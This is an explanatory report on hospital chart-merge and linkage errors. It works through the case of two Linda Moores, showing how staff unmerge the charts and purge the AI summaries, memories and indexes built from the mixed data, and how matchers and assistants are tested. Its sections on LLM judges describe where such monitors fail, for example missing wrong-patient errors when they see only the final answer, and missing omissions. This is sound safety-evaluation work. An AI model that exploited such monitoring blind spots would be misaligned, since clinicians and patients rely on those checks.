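Suppose a hospital has two patients named Linda Moore, born a day apart. On 3 August a clerk mistakes their charts for duplicates and merges them. The software keeps the newer allergy entry, so the second woman's "no known allergies" replaces the first woman's penicillin allergy. On 20 August the second woman comes in with a broken wrist, and a nurse adds a codeine allergy. In September an assistant summarises the merged chart for the first woman's dentist and lists codeine as her only allergy. Her doctor signs the summary into the chart, and the hospital sends the dentist a copy.

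The merge took the clerk a few minutes, but reversing it involves two charts, the dentist's file, and any software that has since read the summary.

### Why separating is harder than joining

HL7's merge operation for FHIR takes every record that points to one patient entry, points it to the other, and marks the first entry inactive. Some systems also clear the inactive entry, including its name and contact details, or delete it. After the merge, the pointers no longer show which chart each test came from. The software can store a provenance entry listing the redirected records in case someone needs to reverse the merge, but HL7 doesn't require it.

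FHIR has no corresponding operation for separating patients. HL7's functional model for record systems (2025) does require systems to be able to unmerge entries, but leaves the method to local policy and law.

*Designing $unmerge*, by Health Samurai, which sells this kind of software, explains which parts of the job a program can do. If the software recorded the merge, it can restore each entry as it stood just before 3 August, which brings back Linda's penicillin allergy. But the nurse added the codeine allergy after the merge, so it has no earlier version, and the program cannot determine which woman it belongs to. By default, Health Samurai leaves such data on the surviving chart and flags it for a person to review.

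Under that default, our Linda's chart would keep the codeine allergy and the other Linda's restored chart would list no known allergies. The second error is more dangerous, because a doctor could give codeine to a woman who is allergic to it. Staff who check only the chart that prompted the complaint could leave the other patient worse off than before the separation.

Other entries belong to one woman but were based on the other's results. If Linda's doctor saw the other woman's HbA1c of 8.4% and prescribed metformin, the prescription has to stay in Linda's history, because she took the tablets. Moving it to the other woman's chart would make both histories false. The doctor has to stop the drug and record why it was started, because no program can work out the reason from the pointers.

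Running totals need to be recalculated for both patients. Health Samurai gives lifetime radiation dose and cumulative opioid use as examples, and suggests that a hospital might block an unmerge until someone has reviewed these totals.

### How hospitals combine and separate charts

Staff fix a duplicate by merging the two charts, and an overlay by moving the misfiled visit to the right person's chart. At the University of Colorado Hospital, merging can drop active orders and temporarily restrict access to the chart.

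*Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences* reports interviews with 15 inpatient staff, including nurses, pharmacists and doctors. Some did not know how to request that duplicate records be consolidated, and others feared that losing orders was a bigger risk than leaving the duplicate alone. They may be right when the patient is still on the ward, because a dropped order can stop that night's medicine, although a duplicate can hide an old allergy. The paper suggests consolidating when a patient has few orders, telling clinicians when it begins, and having the software keep the orders or re-enter them automatically. Niagara Health's *HIM* (2024), a workflow from a hospital group in Ontario, also has staff consider waiting until discharge, for instance if the patient's blood samples are already labeled.

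An assistant should also wait for a merge to finish before writing a summary. HL7 warns that records may be in an indeterminate state until then, so a summary written partway through could leave out data that the software had not yet moved.

Overlays take longer to fix. In *Overlays*, Just and Proffitt estimate that a simple case takes records staff eight hours and one with several visits takes 16 to 30. They also describe twin girls at a Colorado children's hospital whose mixed chart took 16 staff three months to fix. These figures are rough guides at best, because they are several years old and the writers' company sells this kind of clean-up. Just and Proffitt also cite a study of an eight-hospital group that logged 555 overlays in five years, or about nine a month. At 8 to 30 hours each, that would be 74 to 278 staff hours a month.

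In that study, registration staff found 54% of the overlays, clinicians found 6%, and 31% were found through reports of changed identity details. Hospitals corrected most of the overlays within 30 days, which is quick for records work, but an assistant could write many summaries in that time.

Software may only partly undo a wrong link. According to Enterprise Health's manual *Merge Manager Tab*, anything staff added after a merge stays with the surviving patient when they reverse it. Staff cannot move a visit to the other chart, so they have to copy its contents across, delete each condition, medication and allergy it added to the wrong chart, and then delete the visit. Oracle's *Combine and Uncombine 26.04.01* includes a test for hospitals that matches the two Lindas' situation, in which staff add an allergy, separate two patients and check the result.

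### What an assistant leaves behind

These procedures repair the chart. An assistant also leaves text and data in places that the records department may not know about.

| What remains | What staff need to find it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved summary | A list of the records the model read, and their versions | Delete it and write a new one from the separated chart |
| Conversation memory (facts an assistant keeps between chats) | The chat and the record behind each fact | Delete the fact, which stops the assistant from reusing it |
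| Search index (short passages of the chart, stored for quick retrieval) | A record number on every passage | Delete the passages and rebuild the index; otherwise the assistant can still quote a record that has left the chart |
| Copy in another system | A log of who received which version, and when | Ask the recipient to remove it and send a replacement |
| Note signed by a clinician | A link from the note to the summary it came from | Retract the note and file a corrected one |

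Hospitals may not have the information in the middle column. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, requires a label on every record that AI produced or altered. A provenance entry listing the prompt, the patient records the model received and the person who checked the result is optional. Staff would know from the label that AI had a part in the September summary, but not that the summary drew on the codeine entry.

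Provenance lets them search for every text that used the codeine entry, then for every text that used one of those, until a search finds nothing new. Otherwise they would have to reread everything AI has written about either woman since 3 August.

Staff also need to search by date, for everything the assistant wrote about either woman between the merge and the repair, because a search by input misses texts that left something out. The penicillin allergy was missing from the merged chart, so a search for texts that list it as a source returns only the older, correct ones.

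Missed links cause the same difficulty. If the heart clinic's record for Linda Hayes arrives in November, every earlier summary that omits her blood thinner is suspect. Staff can find those summaries if the assistant recorded which sources each one covered.

AHIMA, the professional body for records staff, distinguishes several remedies for signed notes in its *Amendments in the Electronic Health Record Toolkit* (2012). Deletion removes a note without a trace, and AHIMA recommends that systems never allow it. Retraction hides the note from normal view but keeps the original, with a marker so that clinicians can ask to see it. An addendum leaves the note in place and attaches a correction.

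AHIMA accepts an addendum when a doctor has signed a note in the wrong chart. But if a report contains another patient's name, AHIMA calls for a retraction and a clean copy, because the hospital would otherwise breach that patient's privacy each time it released the report. The September note is closer to the second case, since it contains another woman's allergy. Retraction also suits assistants better. A person will probably see an addendum, but software that splits a long chart into parts may give the model the original note without it. Retraction works only if the assistant cannot read retracted notes.

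Software that keeps its own copy of the chart may never receive the correction. HL7 describes a program that periodically requests a patient's new results from a server. If staff merge another chart into hers between requests, the program misses that chart's older results because their dates fall before its last request. Separating the charts would instead leave the program with data it should remove. Once the codeine allergy has moved to the other Linda's chart, a request for changes to our Linda's chart doesn't return it, so the program keeps its old copy. The program has to check for a notice of the change or download the whole chart again.

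*John Moehrke Correction Example* (Moehrke, 2026), a draft by one developer, shows how a FHIR provenance entry can mark a change as a correction, so that other software can recognize the earlier data as wrong rather than out of date.

### What consumer assistants let people delete

Linda has also connected her hospital portal to an assistant on her phone, which now has a record of the codeine allergy. Whether she can remove it depends on the company.

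Linda cannot edit or delete individual records in Google's health app. Google tells users who think their information is wrong to contact the provider. To remove the codeine entry, Linda would have to disconnect the hospital and tick a box that deletes all its records from the app, since disconnecting alone leaves the old data in place. She could reconnect after the hospital had corrected the chart, but if she reconnected sooner, the error would return.

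OpenAI likewise describes no way to delete a single synced record. The profile entries that users can correct do not include allergies. If Linda removes the hospital's account, OpenAI deletes the data synced from it within 30 days. Her chats, including one in which she asked which painkiller to take after the extraction, stay until she deletes them.

Another copy may remain in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations that use those records, so the painkiller chat could leave a memory about codeine. OpenAI's earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, stated that disconnecting a source did not clear chats or memories. The current page mentions only chats in its section on disconnecting, so a user following it could easily overlook the memory.

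In early November, OpenAI said it did not train its models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on the synced records themselves but allows training on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. Linda would have to turn off model improvement to keep the other woman's allergy out of future training data.

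Microsoft's Copilot Health avoids part of the problem by reading connected records as needed during a conversation and not storing them, so a correction at the hospital should reach the next conversation. But Microsoft keeps the conversations for 18 months by default, along with anything the user has saved to a health profile. Linda can delete these one at a time or all at once.

Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. NiaHealth, whose connector passes users' health data to ChatGPT or Claude, says it cannot see or control how those services delete the data. It therefore cannot recall a record it sent by mistake.

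Only the account holder can use these controls. The other Linda Moore cannot delete the record of her allergy from someone else's account, and she probably doesn't know it is there.

### The stranger's allergy, from discovery to repair

While planning pain relief for the extraction, the dentist asks Linda what happened when she took codeine. She says that nothing happened, but that penicillin gives her hives. The dentist corrects the plan and calls the hospital's records department.

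Staff there should protect both women before repairing anything, because the repair may take days. They can list both allergies on both charts, marked as unconfirmed, though each woman will then have to avoid one extra drug for a short time. They should call the doctors treating either woman. Just and Proffitt advise alerting the team that releases records, putting billing on hold and switching off both women's portal access. Staff should also block the assistant from both charts so that it cannot write another summary from mixed data.

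Next they find out who came in on 20 August. They may be able to tell by checking the telephone number given at the desk or the signature on a consent form, or by asking each woman when she last visited the hospital and why. When asked, only the other Linda describes a broken wrist.

A staff member then reverses the merge. The software restores the entries from before 3 August, and the staff member manually assigns the August visit and the codeine allergy to the other Linda. Someone removes the temporary warnings and checks both charts. The University of Mississippi Medical Center's *Use the ORR to Follow Up on Patient Charts* describes a report that lists the follow-up tasks still open after a separation like this.

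The hospital withdraws the September summary, the signed note and the index passages that contain text from them. It cannot delete the dentist's copy, so it asks the practice to remove that copy, sends a new one and asks whether anyone forwarded the old one. Linda deletes the copy, chat and memory in her own assistant. She should not have to file a formal request to get the chart corrected, since US privacy law gives a hospital 60 days to act on one and allows a 30-day extension. If the false entry had come from another clinic, her hospital could have refused the request because it had not created the information.

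The software then has to write a new summary for the dentist from Linda's separated chart and replace any summaries of the other Linda's care written since 3 August, since those could list our Linda's lisinopril. It also has to repeat the allergy check on every prescription for either woman since that date. An order for amoxicillin for our Linda would have passed the original check because the penicillin allergy was missing.

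The hospital tells Linda what was wrong and which documents it has replaced. It probably also has to notify the other Linda of a privacy breach, because her allergy information went to a dentist who has never treated her.

The log keeps the original merge, now marked as reversed, and a separate entry for the reversal. HL7 requires systems to audit every unmerge, and AHIMA wants such entries to include the user, the workstation, the document and the time. The retracted note stays in the background with the reason for its retraction. Since these records still contain both women's allergies, the assistant must not be able to search them as if they were part of the chart.

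Staff should also add a "do not merge" mark, because the two women's names and birth dates are still similar and the matching software could merge their charts again. Health Samurai does not add the mark automatically, since some unmerges only fix a technical error. The mark has no effect at other hospitals that linked their own patient to the merged chart. In the Los Angeles study, Care Everywhere did not recheck existing links, so staff would have to contact those hospitals directly.

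## Testing a system for linkage errors

The hospital that merged the two Linda Moores' records learned of its mistake because a dentist happened to ask one of them about codeine. Testing can find such errors earlier. The hospital has to test the matching software and the assistant separately. In a combined test, good matching can hide the fact that the assistant would accept any stranger's record, and a cautious assistant can hide poor matching.

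### Test records with known answers

The simplest test of matching software uses invented patients, because the person who writes the records knows which ones belong together. *Patient Matching Single Organization Assessment Report* (2026) describes such a test, which the American Immunization Registry Association runs on the vaccination registries of US states, territories and a few cities. Testers send a registry two messages about one invented patient, the first recording a hepatitis A vaccination and the second a hepatitis B vaccination. One detail differs, such as the spelling of the first name. The testers then search for the patient twice, once with each version of that detail, and expect to see both vaccinations.

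In the first quarter of 2026, 57 registries met 96.1% of the measures for combining the two messages and 94.8% of those for finding the patient afterwards. A new street address or email almost never caused a failure. A changed birth date caused the most failures. Eight registries kept the two messages apart, and 12 failed the search.

A registry that keeps a 4 March record apart from a 5 March one would also keep the two Linda Moores apart. It failed here because each pair of records in the assessment belongs to one person. A registry that merged every record it received would therefore get full marks for combining. The association acknowledges this, and adds that the test includes no twins and cannot be used to calculate sensitivity. Both messages also have the same sender and chart number, so a registry can join them without comparing names. A newer version of the test uses several senders.

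A hospital that joins records from many places needs pairs of both kinds, including some that look alike but have opposite answers:

| Two test records | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Margaret and Peggy, with the same surname, birth date and address | One person |
| Anna and Emma, with the same surname, birth date and address | Two people (twins) |
| Linda Moore, 4 March, and Linda Moore, 5 March, with the same mobile number | One person, with a mistyped date |
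| Linda Moore, 4 March, and Linda Moore, 5 March, with different mobile numbers | Two people |
| Linda Moore and Linda Hayes, with the same birth date and email address | One person |

The test should also include searches for people who have no record in the index. Otherwise, software that always picks the closest candidate will do well on it.

Invented records contain only the errors their writer thought of, in proportions the writer chose. Suppose the software fails every pair with a changed surname and passes all the others. Its pass rate will be 95% if such pairs make up 5% of the test, and 60% if they make up 40%. Invented records can therefore show which errors the software makes, but the hospital needs real records to measure how often it makes them.

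### Reviewing real links by hand

Real records don't show which ones belong to the same patient, so people have to judge this themselves. *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review* (Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues, 2022) lists eight things that a study should report: the data set, the choice and cleaning of fields, the grouping of records for comparison, the sampling of pairs, the reviewers' training and rules, how often the reviewers agreed, the software they used, and who they were. Each of these can change a measured error rate, though Gupta and colleagues note that the framework still has to be tried on real data.

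Grouping determines which pairs of records reviewers see. If they see only pairs that share a surname sound code, they will never compare Linda Moore's record with Linda Hayes's, even if the two are the same patient, and the missed link will not be counted as an error.

The number of missed links found depends just as much on the reviewers' rules. In the first Los Angeles study, Ross and colleagues accepted a missed link if the name and birth date agreed, allowing for "misspellings and variations", and at least one contact detail also agreed. They did not define "variations", but they must have included at least some surname changes, since these were the most common fault among the links they confirmed. A team that read the rule strictly would find fewer missed links in the same records.

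Reviewers should use evidence that the software did not use, or they may repeat its mistakes. Ross and colleagues compared the last digits of Social Security numbers, which Care Everywhere's default settings ignore. In the 2026 re-test at the same hospitals, Bell and colleagues searched an online directory to check whether the two names and addresses belonged to one person or two.

Reviewers also should not know what the software decided. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study from Rio de Janeiro, two reviewers knew how each method had classified a pair and could agree or disagree with the classification. A reviewer who is unsure may go along with the software, making it look more accurate than it is.

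For agreement between two reviewers, Gupta and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers in the Indiana study agreed on 96.1% of pairs. If half of the pairs were true matches, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.92. If 95% were true matches, they would agree 90.5% of the time, and kappa would be only 0.59. High raw agreement on a sample full of easy matches is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers handle the hard ones.

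The reviewers' backgrounds matter because reviewers spend much of their time comparing names. Reviewers who don't know that many Spanish speakers use two surnames may reject a true match when the second surname is missing from one record. If the hospital's clerks don't know this either, the test will miss the errors the clerks caused.

A hospital that buys its matching software will probably have to do its own testing for linkage errors. *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* describes one of the first open, independent tests of a widely used commercial matcher on real patient details.

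### How many pairs to review

The limit of about one false link in 7,600 for the first Los Angeles study came from a simple rule, which also shows how many pairs a hospital must review. If a share *p* of all links is false, the chance that *n* links include no false ones is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For the study's 22,923 links:

3 / 22,923 = 0.00013

That is 1.3 per 10,000, at 95% confidence. If Stanford's assistant draws on about 4,500 outside links a week, as assumed earlier, that rate would allow about 30 false links a year.

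If the researchers' screen for suspicious links caught only half of the false ones, the limit doubles to 2.6 per 10,000.

Bell and colleagues sampled at random instead. They sorted patients into eight groups by whether Care Everywhere and a commercial matcher had linked them, then reviewed 200 patients from each of the six groups where the two did not fully agree. They projected 639 false links among the 154,276 that Care Everywhere had made, or 41 per 10,000, which is about thirty times the earlier limit.

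The estimate of 639 false links depends heavily on one pair. The largest group they reviewed had 104,138 patients, and reviewers found one false link among its 188 usable pairs, which accounts for 554 of the 639. The projection is very uncertain, with a range of 54 to 3,336. The lower end, equal to 3.5 per 10,000, is probably too high. It includes 29 false links from a group where reviewers found one in 175, but the exact method that Bell and colleagues used gives a lower limit of less than one for that group. Correcting this brings the lower end to about 1.7 per 10,000, close to the limit from the first study.

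The projection also leaves out 13 of Care Everywhere's links that reviewers could not confirm as true or false. If all 13 were false, the estimate would rise from 0.4% of links to about 3.5%. A hospital should report both figures, because doubtful pairs are likely to include the sparse records that are hardest for software to match.

To show that fewer than one link in 1,000 is false, a hospital must review 3,000 random links and find no errors. It can save effort by sampling more heavily from risky groups, such as links involving very common names or birth dates that differ by one digit, and then weighting each group's error rate by the group's size.

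Random sampling works even less well for missed links, because most non-links are correct. A reviewer could read hundreds of pairs without finding a missed link. Ross and colleagues therefore grouped the non-links by which details agreed. Where birth date, first name and ZIP code agreed but telephone and email did not, 94 of 100 sampled pairs were missed links. Where only the email address agreed, 13 of 100 were. They multiplied each group's rate by its size and added the results to estimate the total number of missed links.

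They did not sample the largest group, 151,051 patients for whom their second search had found no single strong candidate. If 1% of these patients had a record that the software missed, the number of missed links would rise by about 1,500, and sensitivity would fall from 83% to 79%. About 20,000 of these patients had a candidate that shared an email address, a telephone number, or the combination of birth date, first name and ZIP code. Reviewers should start with these 20,000, since a woman whose surname has changed scores too low to count as a strong candidate.

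Another way to sort pairs is by match score. In *Mortality in children under 5 years of age with congenital syphilis*, a Brazilian team reviewed 2,000 pairs from three score bands, including one below 0.90. Reviewing the low band shows how many true links a looser threshold would recover and how many false ones it would add. But the linkage software had kept only the top-scoring candidate for each birth record, so the reviewers could not see a true match that ranked second.

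### Judges and the wrong patient

Developers often test an assistant with a judge, a second language model that grades the first one's work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how well judges find clinical errors, including actions on the wrong patient.

The experiment used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital system with 100 de-identified patients, in which an agent looks up results and proposes orders. Ghafouri collected 193 runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules, then made 416 faulty copies with one planted error each. The eight kinds of error included a tenfold dose, a skipped laboratory check and another patient's record number. Six open models then judged the correct runs and the faulty copies separately.

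A judge that flags everything catches every error, so Ghafouri scored the judges by paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ counts the pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ counts those in which it flagged only the correct run. A judge that flags either everything or nothing scores 0.

When the judges saw the whole run, they flagged the 60 wrong-patient errors in 98% of their verdicts, and their paired discrimination over all eight kinds of error was 0.75. When they saw only the final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged. Their paired discrimination on those errors was −0.01, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Half of the wrong-patient errors left the answer unchanged, so a developer who gives a judge only the final answer will miss them.

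The 98% figure does not carry over to linkage errors. In Ghafouri's test, the task contained one patient's number and the agent's request contained another's, so a judge could find the planted error by comparing the two. In a mixed chart, the other Linda Moore's blood test is filed under our Linda's number, so the judge has no mismatched numbers to find, and the summary agrees with the chart the judge sees.

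Some mixed charts contain a clue to the error, such as a letter with the wrong birth date, but a judge can miss or ignore a contradiction. Judges flagged only 49% of the errors in which an agent misreported a value from the record. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty run, and in nine of them the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

### A paired test for mixed and incomplete charts

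A test for linkage errors can keep Ghafouri's pairing but put the error in the chart instead of in the agent's actions. The tester starts with charts whose links staff have confirmed, makes altered copies of each, and has the assistant summarise the originals and the copies for the same purpose.

| Copy | What the tester changes | What a good summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean chart | Nothing | Gives no warning about links |
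| Obvious stranger | Adds a record with another name and birth date | Leaves the record out and reports it |
| Near-namesake | Adds a record with the same name and a birth date one day later | Shows the record apart, with the reason |
| Bare result | Adds a stranger's test value with no identity details | Shows it apart if a link note expresses doubt |
| Overlay | Adds a stranger's visit under the patient's own details | Questions any clash with the rest of the chart |
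| Missing source, with a trace | Removes the heart clinic's records but leaves a letter that mentions the clinic | Names the clinic as missing |
| Missing source, no trace | Removes every mention of the clinic | States which sources the records cover |
| Harmless edit | Reorders the documents, or adds the patient's own record under a former name | Gives no new warning |

The tester should invent or de-identify the stranger's records, because identifiable records would expose a real patient's private data. The planted fact has to be new to the chart, since the stranger's diabetes would go unnoticed in the summary of a patient who already has it. The tester should also choose facts that would change a decision, such as a diagnosis, an allergy or a blood thinner.

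Removing a fact completely is difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a similar test for consultation notes, in which 32% of facts appeared in more than one place and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a later check. Someone therefore has to search each reduced chart for remaining traces of the blood thinner, including dose changes and the blood tests that monitor it.

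The harmless edits show whether the assistant reacts to the planted error or to any change in the chart. Adding one of the patient's own records of the same length is a particularly useful control, because models can become more willing to accept a new record as the set of records grows. The tester should also run each clean chart twice to measure how much the summaries vary by chance.

Four scores cover what can go wrong:

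- **Contamination** is the share of mixed copies whose summary gives a stranger's fact as the patient's.
- **False reassurance** is the share of reduced copies whose summary denies the missing fact, as in "takes no blood thinner".
- **Flags raised** is the share of altered copies for which the assistant warns about the records, counting only warnings that identify the right record or gap.
- **False alarms** is the share of clean charts and harmless edits for which it gives such a warning.

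Suppose the assistant flags 150 of 400 near-namesake copies and 32 of the 400 matching clean charts, and that 20 charts are flagged in both versions. Then *b*₁₀ is 130 and *b*₀₁ is 12, so paired discrimination is (130 − 12)/400, or 0.295, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05.

Flags and contamination need separate scores because one summary can have both. If an assistant warns that the June test may belong to someone else but still lists diabetes among Linda's conditions, it has flagged the possible error and also contaminated the summary. If contamination is as high in the copies with an obvious stranger as in those with a near-namesake, the assistant is probably ignoring names and birth dates altogether.

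Matching errors affect some patients more often than others, so the tester should report each score separately for groups such as people who have changed surname, twins, newborns, ethnic groups and patients with long charts. If only 40 of the 400 charts belong to women with a new surname, a contamination rate of 50% among them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 385 charts from this group, so the tester has to over-sample it. The eight copies of one chart do not count as eight patients. Ghafouri dealt with the same problem by resampling whole tasks, which kept all the runs of one task together.

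Tests of AI scribes should also include a case where the patient's record and the conversation disagree. Fox and colleagues audited three products, but none had a patient record to draw on, so the audit could not show how a scribe handles such a conflict. The tester can give the scribe a chart that lists diabetes and a recorded consultation in which the patient, Linda, says she has never had it. A good note would include both statements and point out the conflict. A scribe that silently keeps the chart's version would discard the best evidence a hospital is likely to get that the chart mixes two patients' records.

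### Grading what is missing

Judges are much worse at finding missing facts than wrong ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, reports tests of eight judge designs on consultation notes with one error each. Its measure is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting half. The designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the error added or changed something and 0.50–0.63 when it left something out. On this scale 0.5 is a coin flip. For yes-or-no verdicts, it relates to paired discrimination as follows:

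share of pairs ordered correctly = 0.5 + paired discrimination / 2

A score of 0.63 is equivalent to a paired discrimination of only 0.26. None of the eight judges could usefully distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones when they saw one note at a time, as they would in use.

Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and automatically optimising the prompt within the same budget did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one helped. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the flawed notes and 2.7% of the correct ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions.

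A tester who has removed the heart clinic's records knows exactly what is missing, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. The judge only has to decide whether the summary lists a blood thinner, rules one out, or leaves the question open. Ruling out a blood thinner counts as false reassurance. The tester should still check a sample of the judge's answers by hand.

A checker that normally cannot detect missed links can also help in testing. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on doctors' own hospital summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include. The checker then uses a language model to look for each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences in the generated summary. Across 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary among those the checker flagged, compared with 3.3 when a language model also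 chose the sentences.

The tester can give this checker the complete chart and the assistant the reduced one. The checker will also list ordinary omissions, which seem to be common. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five unsupported statements. The tester can subtract the omissions found in the assistant's summary of the complete chart, which leaves roughly those that the missing records caused.

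### Rules for impossible charts

Some mixed charts describe a person who could not exist, and simple rules can find them without a language model. The clearest example is a chart that records care after the patient's death. *Empirical aspects of record linkage across multiple data sets*, a study of Australians assessed for aged care, reports that 0.16% of the group was linked to a death record dated before an assessment or service. This kind of rule finds a false link to a death only if the living patient received care afterwards, so a low count does not prove that the links are good. The researchers also compared full names by hand in three samples of about 1,000 links, and found zero, one and five false links.

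Blood groups are another useful check, because they almost never change. In the United States, about 37% of people are O positive and 36% are A positive, and two unrelated people have different groups about 70% of the time. The check works only when both records include a blood group. If half of hospital charts and a fifth of outside records have one, the check applies to only a tenth of the links and will catch about 7% of the false ones. A person must also investigate any conflict, because a bone marrow transplant can change a patient's blood group and a laboratory can mislabel a sample.

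A hospital could add rules that flag records showing a pregnancy after a hysterectomy, two appendix removals, or same-day visits to clinics hundreds of miles apart. It should avoid rules about values that illness can change, such as blood sugar, since these would flag newly ill patients.

Ghafouri's results suggest combining rules with judges. A set of rules caught 71% of the 416 planted errors, a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The two methods missed different errors. For example, the rules caught none of the 60 wrong medical codes, while the majority vote caught all of them. The gain would probably be smaller for linkage errors. The two Linda Moores are the same sex and age, and if they share a blood group, neither a rule nor a judge may find anything odd. The planted copies from the paired test can show how many mixed charts each method catches.

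### Monitoring after launch

Linkage errors are much rarer in daily use than in a test where half the charts contain one, so most warnings in daily use may be false. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right. The judge caught 85% of errors, and the calculation implies a false alarm on about 2.6% of correct runs. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 8 or 9 of the 10 faulty ones and about 26 of the 990 correct ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of its warnings would be right.

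Mixed charts may be rarer than 1%. If each link has a 1.3 in 10,000 chance of being false and a chart has six links, about 0.08% of charts are mixed. At that rate, only about one warning in 40 would be right, even if the judge found mixed charts as easily as the errors in this experiment. More judges would not help much. Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only from 0.81, the best single judge's score, to 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A hospital should use a judge's warning to pick charts for a person to examine, and should not withhold records because of it.

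Bell and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy again periodically after the first test, because local data change over time. If staff review 300 random links in a month and find no errors, the false-link rate for that month is probably below about 1%. After a year of monthly reviews with no errors, the average rate is probably below about 0.08%. Staff can also track the share of patients for whom the software finds an outside record. If that share drops after the hospital changes its registration form, the new form is probably causing missed links. They can also send the invented patients through the live system, as the immunization registries' test does every quarter.

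Some errors will reach patients anyway, so staff need somewhere to report them. ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, has taken reports of device problems since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the service to mistakes and near misses involving AI. In its survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety managers, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey was small and does not give an error rate, but the number who were unsure suggests that many errors go unrecognised.

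According to its *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, ECRI investigates each report, notifies the manufacturer if it finds a hazard, and tells the person who reported it what it learned. For a linkage error, the assistant's manufacturer may be the wrong company to notify. A doctor who sees diabetes in the summary of a patient who doesn't have it will probably report that the AI made it up. Whoever handles the report should first check whether diabetes appears in the records the assistant read and, if it does, find out whose record it came from. The report should therefore include the summary, a list of those records and the link confidence for each.

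Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, told a conference that ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI by November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI also has a contract from the Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use, and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable.

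Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has authority to act when a tool fails. For linkage errors, the hospital needs to establish who can immediately block the assistant from one patient's chart, who can switch it off everywhere if the matching software has made many false links, and who decides when it is safe to turn it back on.

Having a doctor read every summary may provide less protection than it seems to. In Schabacker's example of AI-assisted X-ray readings, requiring a clinician to look at each image doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors. A hospital could measure this for mixed charts by planting another patient's result in some of the summaries in a training exercise and counting how many doctors ask whose result it is.
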